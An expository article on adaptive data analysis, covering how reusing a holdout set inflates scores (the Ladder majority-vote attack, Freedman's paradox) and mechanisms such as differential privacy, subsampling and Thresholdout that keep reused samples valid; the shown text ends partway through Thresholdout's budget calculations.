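# Adaptive data analysis, the reusable holdout, and AI policies that adapt to their evaluators

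## How reusing a test set makes its scores misleading

Adaptive data analysis is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies what happens when people use the results of one analysis to choose the next analysis of the same data. In machine learning, the data are usually a test set, a collection of examples with known answers that developers use to score their models. These scores are reliable only while the model does not depend on the test set. The central questions are how reliable they remain once it does, and whether the theory that answers this for human analysts also holds for an AI system that adapts to whatever scores its outputs.

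Suppose a developer has written a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and wants to know how often it will be right on the photographs that users supply. Nobody can check all of those, so the developer measures how often the program is right on a sample. The **population** is the distribution that the test examples come from and that the score is meant to describe. The **holdout set**, or test set, is the finite sample from the population that the developer keeps out of training and uses to score models. If the program is right on 91.2% of the holdout set and would be right on 90.5% of the population, the difference of 0.7 percentage points is the **sampling error**.

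A **statistical query** is a request for the average value, over the population, of a function that takes values between 0 and 1. A program's accuracy at labeling photographs is one example, where the function is 1 for a photograph labeled correctly and 0 for any other. The share of people over six feet tall is another. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which began the general study of the problem, builds its theory on such queries, partly because most standard analyses can be done with them, without direct access to the data. The obvious way to answer a query is to report the average on the holdout set, which differs from the population average by exactly the sampling error.

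An **adaptive analyst** is any person or system that chooses the next query based on earlier answers from the same sample, whatever the motive. This includes a team that wants to cheat in a competition, and also a careful engineer who tries several training settings and keeps the one with the best test score. Smith and Ullman (2025) list this routine step, known as hyperparameter tuning, among their examples in *Adaptive Data Analysis*. Adaptive analysis is also normal practice in machine learning. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statisticians prescribed keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning practitioners put them on the internet.

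### Models fixed in advance

Take a holdout set of n examples and one model that the developer finished before anyone looked at them. Each example contributes a 1 or a 0 to the score, the contributions are independent, and each has the model's population accuracy as its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such numbers can stray. For any margin ε,

P(sampling error larger than ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n).

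Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n), the margin that holds with 95% confidence. With n = 10,000 this is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A holdout set is convenient because the inequality requires only that the model and the sample be independent, regardless of how the model works or how the developer built it.

Now suppose there are k models, all fixed in advance. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The right-hand side therefore grows to 2k·exp(−2ε²n), and the margin to √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n). With 10,000 examples, the margin is 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because k is inside a logarithm. The margin also covers all k scores at once, so a developer with 1,000 models can pick the best-scoring one afterwards and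 still quote its score to within 2.3 points.

Both results no longer apply when the choice of a model depends on earlier scores. Hoeffding's inequality requires the test examples to be drawn independently of the model. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that when a team changes its model after seeing a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout data, which invalidates the classic guarantee. The union bound must also cover every model the analyst might have submitted if the scores had been different, not only the k models submitted, and the number of possible models can grow exponentially with the number of scores returned. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths".

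### A majority vote on coin flips

The extent of the damage is easiest to see when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two labels each item in the population gets, so every rule has a population accuracy of 50%. The holdout set contains 10,000 of these items, and the analyst sees only the scores of their submissions, never the labels.

The analyst generates 1,000 random labellings, each a full list of guesses made without looking at the items, and submits them for scoring. If a labelling scores below 50%, the analyst reverses all its guesses, which turns a score of 49.3%, for example, into 50.7%. The analyst then takes the majority vote of the 1,000 labellings on each item, breaking ties with a coin toss, and submits the result, which scores about 60%.

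A single random labelling is right on about 5,000 of the 10,000 items, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ¼) = 50. The number of correct items is approximately normally distributed, so it differs from 5,000 by an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, which is 40 items. Reversing every labelling that scores below 5,000 turns its shortfall into an equal excess, so the average labelling is then right on about 5,040 items, or 50.4%. For a test set of n items, the average edge over chance is about 0.4/√n.

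Each item gets 1,000 votes, and each vote is right with probability 50.4%, so the right votes lead by 8 on average. Because the analyst drew the labellings independently, the votes on an item are independent too, and their lead has a standard deviation of about √1,000, or 32 votes. The majority is right whenever the lead is positive, which happens with probability of about Φ(8/32) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

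With k labellings and n items the average lead is 0.8·k/√n and its standard deviation √k. Dividing one by the other gives the general formula:

holdout accuracy of the vote ≈ Φ(0.8·√(k/n)).

When k equals n, the vote's accuracy on the holdout set reaches Φ(0.8), or 79%. On other items the vote is right half the time, because the scores carry no information about them and reversing a labelling is as likely to hurt as to help.

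| Labellings submitted (k) | 95% margin for k models fixed in advance | Vote's accuracy on 10,000 holdout items | Vote's accuracy on the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 79% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 2.7 points | 94% | 50% |

For small k the false gain is close to √(k/n)/π. At fifty submissions it is already 2.25 points, which exceeds the margin of 1.95. Picking the best of many submissions produces a much smaller false gain. The highest scorer among 1,000 random labellings gets about 51.6%, well within what the union bound allows. The other eight points come from using the scores to build a new labelling.

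The union bound does hold if it counts every vote that could result. The vote depends on 1,000 yes-or-no facts, namely whether each labelling scored below half. Once the analyst has drawn the labellings, there are therefore at most 2^1000 possible votes, all fixed before anyone consults the test set. Putting 2^1000 in place of k in the margin gives 18.7 points, a valid but loose limit on the 10 points the analyst gained. Because the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, sampling error can grow like √(k/n) under adaptive choice, compared with √(log k / n) for models fixed in advance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes this gap as an exponential loss in k.

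Blum and Hardt (2015) devised the attack in *The Ladder* to probe the leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle shows each team a public score during the contest and ranks the teams at the end on labels it has held back. In the original version, the analyst discards the labellings with an error above one half and takes a vote of the rest. This removes about half the voters, so 1,000 submissions against 10,000 items would yield 57%, compared with 60% if the discarded labellings were reversed instead. Blum and Hardt proved that, with probability at least two thirds, the vote beats chance by an amount of order √(k/n). They also tested the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. As submissions accumulated, the vote's public score kept improving, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Their defence,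 the Ladder leaderboard, releases a new score only for a clear improvement.

Rounding the scores gives only weak protection. The theorem requires answers accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,000 labels, and Kaggle reported scores to 0.00001. An analyst who sees the test items and receives exact scores can do much better than a vote. Changing one guess in a submission moves the score up or down by 1/n, depending on whether the new guess is right, so repeating this for each item recovers every label in about n submissions. Coarse rounding prevents this because a single item no longer moves the score, but the vote still works with a smaller gain, and it doesn't require seeing the items.

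The attack also requires hardly any adaptivity, since the first k submissions ignore each other's scores and only the final one uses them. Dwork and colleagues describe an attack with the same structure, in which an analyst has n records of d numerical attributes, all of them independent noise with mean zero. The analyst notes whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative and builds a linear rule from the signs. The rule's average value is exactly zero in the population, but its expected value on the sample is √(2/π)·√(d/n), with the same constant of about 0.8 for the same reason.

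A developer could come close to this attack by accident. Feldman and colleagues improved it by giving each labelling a weight that depends on its score, and they note that the result resembles boosting, a standard technique that combines many weak models into a stronger one. Somebody who averages the submissions that did well on the leaderboard is running a mild form of the attack. But the attack is a worst case, in which the labels are coin flips and the analyst uses every submission to extract them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examines over a hundred real Kaggle competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting, in which models fit chance patterns in the holdout set.

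### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians encountered this problem well before leaderboards existed. In 1983 David Freedman published a short note on a routine practice in regression, the method that explains one quantity as a weighted sum of others. In Hardt's example, a researcher studying blood pressure has hundreds of variables on what people eat, keeps those that look promising in the data, fits a regression on them and reports how significant the fit is. The researcher uses data from the same people to select the variables and to test the fit.

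Freedman tried this on pure noise. The data had 100 rows and 51 columns of independent random numbers, with one column in the role of the response and the other 50 as possible explanations. Freedman fitted the full regression, dropped the weak variables and fitted again. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, reran the simulation 1,000 times, keeping the variables whose individual p-value was below 25%. (A p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least as strong.)

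In the first fit, the 50 variables explained on average half of the variation in the response, which is about what 50 arbitrary columns would explain by chance in 100 rows. The F-test, which checks a regression as a whole, accounts for this. The F statistic averaged 1.05, where noise should give about 1, and the p-value averaged 0.50, so the test correctly showed no sign of a relationship.

After the screening, the surviving variables explained 31% of the variation. The F statistic averaged 3.28 and the p-value averaged 0.011, well below the usual 5% threshold. About a dozen of the 50 noise variables survived, and a dozen noise variables chosen in advance would explain about 12% of the variation. The F-test compares the 31% with that 12%, without accounting for the 38 or so variables that the researcher tried and dropped.

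In the terms of adaptive analysis, the first regression is a batch of queries and the second is a query that depends on the answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, explain the paradox this way, as overfitting through one adaptive choice. Sorrell (2025), in *Theory of Replicable ML*, gives a version even closer to the majority vote. The learner has a sample of m examples, each with a yes-or-no label and many yes-or-no features. It keeps every feature that agrees with the label on at least a fraction 1/2 + 1/√m of the sample, and predicts by majority vote among those features. When the features are noise, this is Blum and Hardt's attack with columns of data in place of submissions, though a student might well think it a sensible way to choose features.

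Reusing data to choose variables can also make confidence intervals unreliable and exaggerate real effects. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, simulated 40 rows of noise with 20 candidate variables and applied stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time according to their significance. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected variables contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. With a stricter entry threshold of 5%, the figure falls to zero, because a variable then enters the model only if its interval excludes zero. They also planted one weak real effect of size 0.05 among seven noise variables. When stepwise selection chose it, the average estimate was 0.168, more than three times the true size, because the effect passed the test mostly in samples that happened to exaggerate it.

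The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for each step, such as choosing the variables on one half of the sample and fitting them on the other. This works well for a single step, but over a long chain of steps the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of questions. An analyst who wants 10,000 unused examples for each of 1,000 adaptive questions has to collect ten million, whereas 10,000 would have been enough for 1,000 questions fixed in advance. Pre-registration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, avoids the need for this extra data by ruling out adaptivity, but Hardt considers it too restrictive for most modern data work.

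### Terms from AI training

The analyst can also be an AI system, and describing that case requires a few more terms. A **policy** is an AI model seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions, and an **evaluator** is the function that scores them. In **reinforcement learning**, the evaluator scores the policy's outputs and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Where no simple check exists, developers often use a **learned reward model**, which learns from human judgements to predict which outputs people would prefer, or a **language model judge**, which is a text-generating model instructed to grade the output. Such judges are biased in their own favour, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. **Goodhart's law** is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was supposed to measure once somebody works hard to raise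 it.

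## How noisy answers keep a reused sample valid

Data splitting is the safest way to answer adaptive questions. It gives each of k questions a fresh part of the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for every answer. For all k answers to lie within a margin α of their population averages with 95% confidence, each part needs ln(2k/0.05)/(2α²) examples. For 1,000 questions and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 530 examples per question, or 530,000 in total.

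An approach that needs less data keeps the sample whole and limits what the answers reveal about it. The analyst has access to the holdout set only through a **mechanism**, a procedure that determines what each answer reveals. The simplest useful mechanism computes the sample average and adds a small random number.

In the majority vote on coin flips, the scores of 1,000 random labellings varied around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the analyst exploited those variations to reach 60%. Suppose the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of two points to every score. The reported scores still separate a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60%. But a labelling that scores 50.4% on the holdout set now appears worse than chance 42% of the time. On each example, the right votes lead by about 2 on average, down from 8, and the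 final vote scores about 52%.

The analyst could submit each labelling 16 times and average the answers, which would bring the noise back down to half a point. This takes 16 times as many queries, so any guarantee has to depend on how many queries the mechanism answers.

### Differential privacy

A guarantee against every possible analyst requires a measure of how strongly the answers depend on any single example. **Differential privacy** is such a measure. It comes from work on confidential data, where the aim is to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, and every set E of possible outputs,

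P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here ε is a privacy parameter and no longer the margin of error. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, replacing one example can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.05. The term δ allows for rare exceptions and has to be very small.

An exact average fails this test. If a model is right on 9,120 of 10,000 examples, the reported score is always 91.20%. Replacing one example can change the score to 91.21%, so the probability of reporting 91.20% drops from one to zero.

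The same problem affects any mechanism that doesn't use randomness. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force a deterministic mechanism with n examples into an error above 0.1 within about n log n queries. In the simplest version of their attack, the population is uniform over the numbers 1 to N, and the analyst lists every sample the mechanism might hold. With a threshold query, the analyst asks what share of the population is at most j. Accurate answers must rise from 0 to 1 as j increases. Raising j by one can change the answer only if the sample contains the number j, and few of the possible samples do. The share of possible samples that would produce an answer above 0.5 therefore changes gradually, and at some j it is about half. The mechanism's actual answer at that j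 rules out about half of the list. After about n log N such queries, only the true sample is left, and the analyst can ask a query that overfits to it completely.

Randomised mechanisms can answer about n² queries from a sample of size n. According to Cohen and colleagues, a deterministic mechanism can match this if the analyst's computing power is limited. The mechanism extracts a few random bits from the sample and stretches them with a cryptographic generator.

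Differential privacy has two properties that older measures of stability lack. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a 2017 survey, explains that these properties let designers build interactive mechanisms from separate private parts.

**Post-processing** means that no computation on a private output can make it less private unless it uses the data again. For any function f, f(output) lands in a given set exactly when the output lands in a corresponding set, and the definition of privacy already covers every set. The analyst sees the sample only through the mechanism, so their next query is a function of private answers and is itself private. The theory therefore needs no assumptions about how the analyst chooses queries. In their founding 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues use this property to treat the mechanism and the analyst as one private algorithm whose outputs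 are the queries.

**Composition** describes how privacy weakens over many answers. If each of k answers is (ε, δ)-private, all k together are roughly (ε√k, kδ)-private, up to a logarithmic factor, even when each query depends on earlier answers. The loss in ε grows with √k instead of k because the evidence that successive answers provide about one example can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares this with total variation stability, a weaker measure that bounds only the absolute change in probabilities and under which the loss grows in proportion to k.

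### The transfer theorem

By the **transfer theorem**, if a private mechanism's answers are close to the sample averages, they are also close to the population averages. Privacy alone is not enough, since a mechanism that always reports 50% is perfectly private but not useful.

The argument rests on an old observation that researchers attribute to Frank McSherry. Suppose a private procedure examines a sample and outputs a query q. If we replace one example x in the sample with a fresh one from the population and run the procedure again, the distribution of q hardly changes, by the definition of privacy. In the second run, x had no influence on the choice of q, so the expected value of q(x) equals the expected population average of q. The expected value of q(x) in the first run must be close to that. Repeating this for every example shows that, in expectation, the sample average of the chosen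 query differs from its population average by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. With ε = 0.05, this is about five percentage points.

This result concerns only an expectation, so a mechanism could still go badly wrong on rare occasions. Bassily and colleagues ruled that out with an imaginary algorithm they call a monitor:

1. Suppose the mechanism has a probability β of giving at least one answer that is off by more than α.
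2. The monitor runs about 1/β separate copies of the whole exchange, each on its own sample, and outputs the query with the largest error. It may consult the true population to find this query, because it exists only inside the proof.
3. With that many copies, at least one probably contains a bad answer. Since the answers are close to the sample averages, the monitor's query has a sample average far from its population average.
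4. The monitor is as private as the mechanism. Changing one example affects only one copy, and picking the worst query is post-processing.
5. McSherry's argument, extended to several samples, shows that no private algorithm can output such a query. The assumption in step 1 is therefore false.

For statistical queries, their theorem requires the mechanism to be (α/64, αβ/32)-private and its answers to stay within α/8 of the sample averages except with probability αβ/16. These constants are demanding, since a margin of ten points (α = 0.1) requires ε to be about 0.0016.

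Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, found a shorter proof with much better constants. Suppose a mechanism is (ε, δ)-private and its answers all lie within α of the sample averages except with probability β. Then, for any positive c and d, all its answers lie within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population averages, except with probability β/c + δ/d.

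Their proof considers replacing the sample, after the exchange is over, with a new one drawn from its posterior distribution, which is the distribution of samples given the full record of questions and answers. The pair of sample and record has the same joint distribution as before, so the answers are just as likely to be close to the averages on the new sample as to those on the old one. Because the mechanism gave its answers before the redraw, they can be reliably close to the averages on the new sample only if they are close to the posterior average, meaning the average over all the samples that the record leaves possible, weighted by probability. The answers are therefore within α + c of the posterior average, except with probability β/c. This argument does not use privacy.

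Privacy then keeps the posterior average close to the population average. By Bayes' rule, seeing the record changes the probability that the sample contains a given example by the same factor as that example's presence changes the probability of the record. Privacy limits this factor to about e^ε. The posterior average therefore lies within (e^ε − 1) + 2d of the population average, except with probability δ/d. Adding this margin to the earlier one gives the theorem.

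Under the coin-flip attack, exact scores fail at the second step. They match the sample perfectly, but after 1,000 of them the majority vote's posterior average is 60%, compared with a population average of 50%. Jung and colleagues suggest that the posterior may also help explain why some analysts overfit less than the worst case allows, since they may choose queries on which the posterior and the population hardly differ.

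### What Gaussian noise costs

The **Gaussian mechanism** answers each query with the sample average plus noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Replacing one of n examples moves a sample average by at most 1/n, so each answer is private to a degree of about 1/(nσ). By composition, k answers together have ε of about √k/(nσ). The transfer theorem requires ε to be no larger than about α, and the noise itself must not exceed α. Setting σ and ε both equal to α gives √k/(nα) = α, or

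n ≈ √k/α²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Splitting requires about k/α². Bassily and colleagues were the first to prove the √k/α² bound. The founding paper of Dwork and colleagues had √k/α^2.5.

The table shows how many examples are enough to keep all k answers within ten percentage points of the population averages with 95% confidence. These sample sizes come from numerically minimising the formula of Jung and colleagues.

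| Questions (k) | All fixed in advance | Adaptive, fresh part for each | Adaptive, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 410 | 41,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 640 | 6.4 million | 920,000 |
| 100,000 | 760 | 76 million | 3.1 million |

Below about 300 questions, splitting the sample requires less data. At 1,000 questions, the best noise has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and ε for the whole exchange is about 0.047. The largest of the 1,000 noise terms accounts for a little under five of the ten points of error allowed, and the privacy term accounts for about the same.

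Ten points is a wide margin of error for a benchmark. For a margin of one point, answering 1,000 questions requires about 29 million examples with added noise and 53 million with splitting the data. Jung and colleagues say this research had done little to change practice, largely because earlier versions of the bound beat splitting only on enormous data sets.

A newer mechanism needs far fewer examples when the margin is small. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved that about √k/α + 1/α² examples are enough, again up to logarithmic factors, and verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For 10,000 questions and a margin of one point, √k/α² is a million, while the new expression is 20,000. The omitted logarithmic factors may be large, so these figures show how the two bounds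 scale and shouldn't be used to plan sample sizes. The new bound nearly matches the known lower bound, which leaves little room for improvement in the general case.

### Answers short enough to count

The union bound gives a second way to keep a reused sample valid, without privacy or noise. It generalises the count of 2^1000 possible votes in the coin-flip attack. If everything the analyst has learned from the sample fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible next queries, so the number of examples required grows in proportion to b. If the analyst also flips coins, the argument applies separately to each outcome of the flips. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this the description-length approach and note that it makes no assumption about how the data were generated.

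The simplest way to keep answers short is to round them. Suppose the mechanism rounds each sample average to the nearest multiple of two percentage points. Each question then has 51 possible answers, so there are at most about 51^(k−1) possible queries by the last of k questions. Rounding can shift an answer by up to one point, which leaves nine of the ten points of margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 240 examples per question. For 1,000 questions that is 240,000 examples, slightly fewer than Gaussian noise requires and less than half of what splitting requires. For 10,000 questions it is 2.4 million, far more than noise requires. The number of examples needed with rounding grows in proportion to k, as the result of Cohen and colleagues would suggest, since rounding is deterministic.

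The approach works much better when most answers reveal almost nothing. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, built a mechanism that keeps an internal model of the data and answers from it whenever the model's answer is close enough to the sample average. Otherwise, it answers from the sample and corrects the model. Huh proved that the number of corrections stays below a limit that does not depend on k. A short list of each correction's timing, answer and direction is therefore enough to reconstruct the whole exchange without the sample. The proof applies the union bound to these lists, so the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of k.

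This requires prior knowledge of the population. The mechanism must be able to draw from a known distribution, and no example may be more than 1/λ times as likely in the population as in that distribution. The mechanism then needs on the order of log(k/α)/(λα⁴) examples. Labelled data can meet the condition with λ = 1/2 if each input has a definite yes-or-no label and the distribution of inputs is known, because the mechanism can draw an input and label it at random, and the label will be right half the time. Nobody knows the distribution of inputs for a test set of real photographs. The required sample size also grows quickly as the margin α shrinks, by a factor of about 16 each time α is halved.

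### Max-information

Privacy and short answers protect the sample in different ways. Publishing the label of one particular example reveals a single bit but isn't private, while a mechanism that reports noisy averages to twenty decimal places can be private even though its answers are long. An analyst might well use a private procedure for one step and a short answer for another, and then neither the privacy argument nor the short-answer argument covers the whole analysis.

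Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced a quantity that covers both. The **max-information** between a sample S and an output Y is

I∞(S; Y) = log₂ max P[S = s | Y = y] / P[S = s],

where the maximum runs over all samples s and outputs y. It is the largest factor by which seeing an output can raise the probability of any particular sample, measured in bits. If the max-information is m bits, an event that would have probability p for an output chosen independently of the sample has probability of at most 2^m·p for the actual output.

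If a researcher sees an output with a max-information of 5 bits and then picks a hypothesis to test on the same data, the risk of a false positive grows by a factor of at most 2⁵ = 32. The researcher can therefore keep that risk below 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This works for any valid test, including those whose statistic is not an average.

An output of b bits has low max-information. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the definition equals P[Y = y | S = s] / P[Y = y], which is at most 1/P[Y = y]. Outputs that each have probability below β/2^b have total probability at most β, and for every other output the ratio is at most 2^b/β. Approximate max-information ignores events of total probability up to β, so it is at most b + log₂(1/β) bits.

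For a private procedure with δ = 0, replacing all n examples one at a time changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^(εn). This limits the max-information to about 1.44·εn bits for any distribution of samples. When the examples are independent, most of these changes cancel, and the approximate max-information is of order ε²n. With ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the first bound is about 720 bits, while ε²n is 25.

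Max-information adds up over adaptive steps, so an analyst can mix the two kinds of procedure and add the bits. However, the bounds that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved for private procedures hold only for δ = 0, so they don't cover the Gaussian mechanism, which needs a positive δ. The gap between 720 and 25 also shows how much the theory gains from independent examples. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) describes the independent case as relatively well understood after a decade of work and the correlated case as much less so. Test sets often contain correlated examples, such as several questions about the same document.

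### Subsampling in place of added noise

Answering each query from a random part of the sample also makes the answers noisy. In *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Blanc (2023) proved that this noise is enough by itself to keep a reused sample valid. For each query q, Blanc's mechanism draws examples at random from the sample, with replacement. It records a yes for each drawn example x with probability q(x), then reports the fraction of yeses.

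For a model with 50% accuracy, the answer from 625 votes varies around the sample average with a standard deviation of 0.5/√625, or two percentage points. This is as much noise as in the coin-flip example at the start, but nobody has to choose a noise distribution. For a model with 99% accuracy, the standard deviation is only 0.4 points. Both the noise and Blanc's bound on the error shrink as accuracy nears 100%. If there are enough votes to guarantee a margin of five points or better for a 50% accurate model, the same sample and number of votes guarantee a margin about one fifth as large for a 99% accurate one.

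The proof measures how much information the answers carry about the sample, and Blanc showed that all the answers together carry at most 4/n times the total number of votes. More generally, if T adaptive queries each examine w randomly chosen examples and each have |Y| possible outputs, the outputs stay representative of the population as long as n is at least of order w√(T·|Y|). Using fresh examples for every query would require wT examples. Gaussian noise gives the same improvement from T to √T, and the sample size for statistical queries is also of order √T/τ², where τ sets the margin of error.

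Subsampling is faster, since each answer uses only about n/√T examples. It also works when the output is a category and there is no obvious way to add noise. And many procedures already subsample, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts a model using a small random batch of examples at a time. But the guarantee covers a procedure only if each output comes from a small set of possible values, so it does not cover one that outputs full-precision gradients with millions of numbers.

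Blanc's analysis does not use differential privacy, and the subsampled answers are generally not private enough for the transfer theorem to give a useful bound. A vote can reveal a lot about the example it came from, but it reveals little about the whole sample because the analyst doesn't know which example that was.

### Counting rounds of adaptivity

The bounds so far allow every question to depend on every earlier answer, but many analyses are less adaptive. An analysis has r **rounds of adaptivity** if its questions can be split into r batches, where each question depends only on answers to earlier batches. Questions fixed in advance take one round. Freedman's paradox and the majority vote take two, because the final question depends on the answers to a first batch of questions fixed in advance.

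*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the error of exact averages can already grow like √(k/n) with two rounds, and that further rounds do not make the bound worse if the mechanism rounds off the averages sensibly.

Splitting the sample takes few examples when there are few rounds, because each round needs only one fresh part. With k questions in r rounds, the sample size is r·ln(2k/0.05)/(2α²). The majority vote has 1,000 labellings and one final vote, so two parts of about 530 examples each are enough for a margin of ten points. Gaussian noise needs 270,000 examples for the same margin. For 1,000 questions, noise needs fewer examples than splitting once there are about 500 rounds.

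Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They first asked for the correlation between a label and each of 400 attributes, then built a classifier from the answers and asked one last question about it. Answering with exact averages gave a large error on the last question, and data splitting gave the smallest. In a second analysis of 400 rounds, each question depended on the earlier answers, and Gaussian noise reduced the error.

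The analyst has to know the number of rounds in advance to choose the right mechanism. Liu and colleagues wrote a tool, AdaptFun, that estimates this number from the code of an analysis. AdaptFun builds a graph of which queries can influence which others, weights it by how often each step can run, and searches for the longest chain. They proved that the estimate is never lower than the true number. The tool works only on analyses written as programs, so it can't help a researcher who studies a chart and then decides what to try next.

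Dwork and colleagues proved in their founding paper that about r·log k/α² examples are enough even if nobody knows where one round ends and the next begins. Their method compares answers from different parts of the data and moves on to a new part only when the analyst has started to overfit the old one. The analyst therefore uses up data only in rounds that cause overfitting. Thresholdout, a mechanism for reusing a holdout set, develops this idea further.

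## Thresholdout and the Ladder: revealing a score only when it matters

An analyst mostly uses a holdout set to check whether a result from the training set holds up. When it does, the training score is already a good estimate, and the exact holdout score adds little except information to overfit to. Dwork and colleagues based the **Thresholdout** mechanism on this observation, in the same 2015 paper that introduced max-information. Thresholdout returns the training score when the two scores are close, and a noisy holdout score when they are far apart.

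### Thresholdout step by step

The analyst can study the training set freely but can access the holdout set only through the mechanism. The analyst submits statistical queries, each a request for the average of some function φ. The owner of the holdout set chooses a threshold T, such as 0.04, a noise parameter τ, and a **query budget** B, which is the number of informative answers the mechanism can give before its guarantee lapses. The mechanism draws all its noise from Laplace distributions. A draw from Lap(b) is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its absolute value averages b.

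1. Before the first query, draw γ from Lap(4τ) and set the working threshold to T + γ.
2. When a query φ arrives, stop answering if the remaining budget is below one.
3. Otherwise, compute the average of φ on the training set and on the holdout set, and take the absolute difference.
4. Draw η from Lap(8τ) and compare the difference with T + γ + η.
5. If the difference is no larger, return the training average and leave the budget unchanged.
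6. If the difference is larger, draw ξ from Lap(2τ) and return the holdout average plus ξ. Subtract one from the budget and draw a new γ.

In their introduction, Dwork and colleagues mistakenly describe the answer in step 6 as the training average plus noise. The algorithm and its proof use the holdout average.

The majority vote on coin flips shows how this works. Suppose the training set and the holdout set each contain 10,000 coin-flip items, T is four percentage points, and the noise is small enough to ignore. The analyst submits 1,000 random labellings. Each scores close to 50% on both sets, so the gap is below T and the mechanism returns the training score, which carries no information about the holdout labels. The vote built from these 1,000 scores is right on about 60% of the training set but only 50% of the holdout set. This ten-point gap exceeds T, so the mechanism returns a holdout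 score of about 50%, and the whole attack uses one unit of budget.

### Why confirmations are free

Only the answers in step 6 use up budget, because Thresholdout uses the **sparse vector technique**, a standard differential privacy tool for answering a long series of yes-or-no questions when few of the answers are yes.

The queries between one draw of γ and the next consist of any number of confirmations followed by a single disagreement. Replacing one of the n holdout examples moves every holdout average, and therefore every difference in step 3, by at most 1/n. If γ were larger by 1/n, all the confirmations would come out as before, however many there were. Because γ comes from Lap(4τ), the larger value is less likely by a factor of at most e^(1/(4τn)). To preserve the disagreement as well, its η has to shift by up to 2/n, which adds another factor of e^(1/(4τn)) because η comes from Lap(8τ).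 The noisy average in step 6 adds a factor of e^(1/(2τn)).

Multiplying the three factors gives e^(1/(τn)), so each unit of budget adds 1/(τn) to the privacy parameter ε. Over the full budget B, Thresholdout is therefore (B/(τn), 0)-private. By the stronger composition rule, under which privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of answers, it is also (√(8B·ln(2/δ))/(τn), δ)-private for any positive δ.

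### The two budgets

Thresholdout's answers are valid for the population because of the transfer theorem, which requires the privacy parameter to be no larger than roughly the sampling error that the analyst can accept. Dwork and colleagues take τ as the acceptable sampling error. Setting B/(τn) equal to τ gives the first budget:

B = τ²n.

The square-root rule gives a second budget, where β is the probability of failure:

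B = C·τ⁴n² / ln(1/(τβ)), with C = 1/1400.

The owner of the holdout set can use whichever is larger. The accuracy theorem then covers every answer aᵢ that the mechanism gives before the budget runs out. Under the first budget, for any t > 0,

P(|aᵢ − population average| > T + (t + 1)τ) ≤ 6·exp(−τ²n) + exp(−t/8).

Under the second budget, β replaces the term 6·exp(−τ²n). The margin on the left is the sum of T for the gap allowed in step 5, τ for sampling error, and tτ for noise.

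With τ = β = 0.05, the formulas give these budgets:

| Holdout examples (n) | First budget, τ²n | Second budget, Cτ⁴n²/ln(1/(τβ)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.07 |
| 1 million | 2,500 | 745 |
| 10 million | 25,000 | 74,500 |

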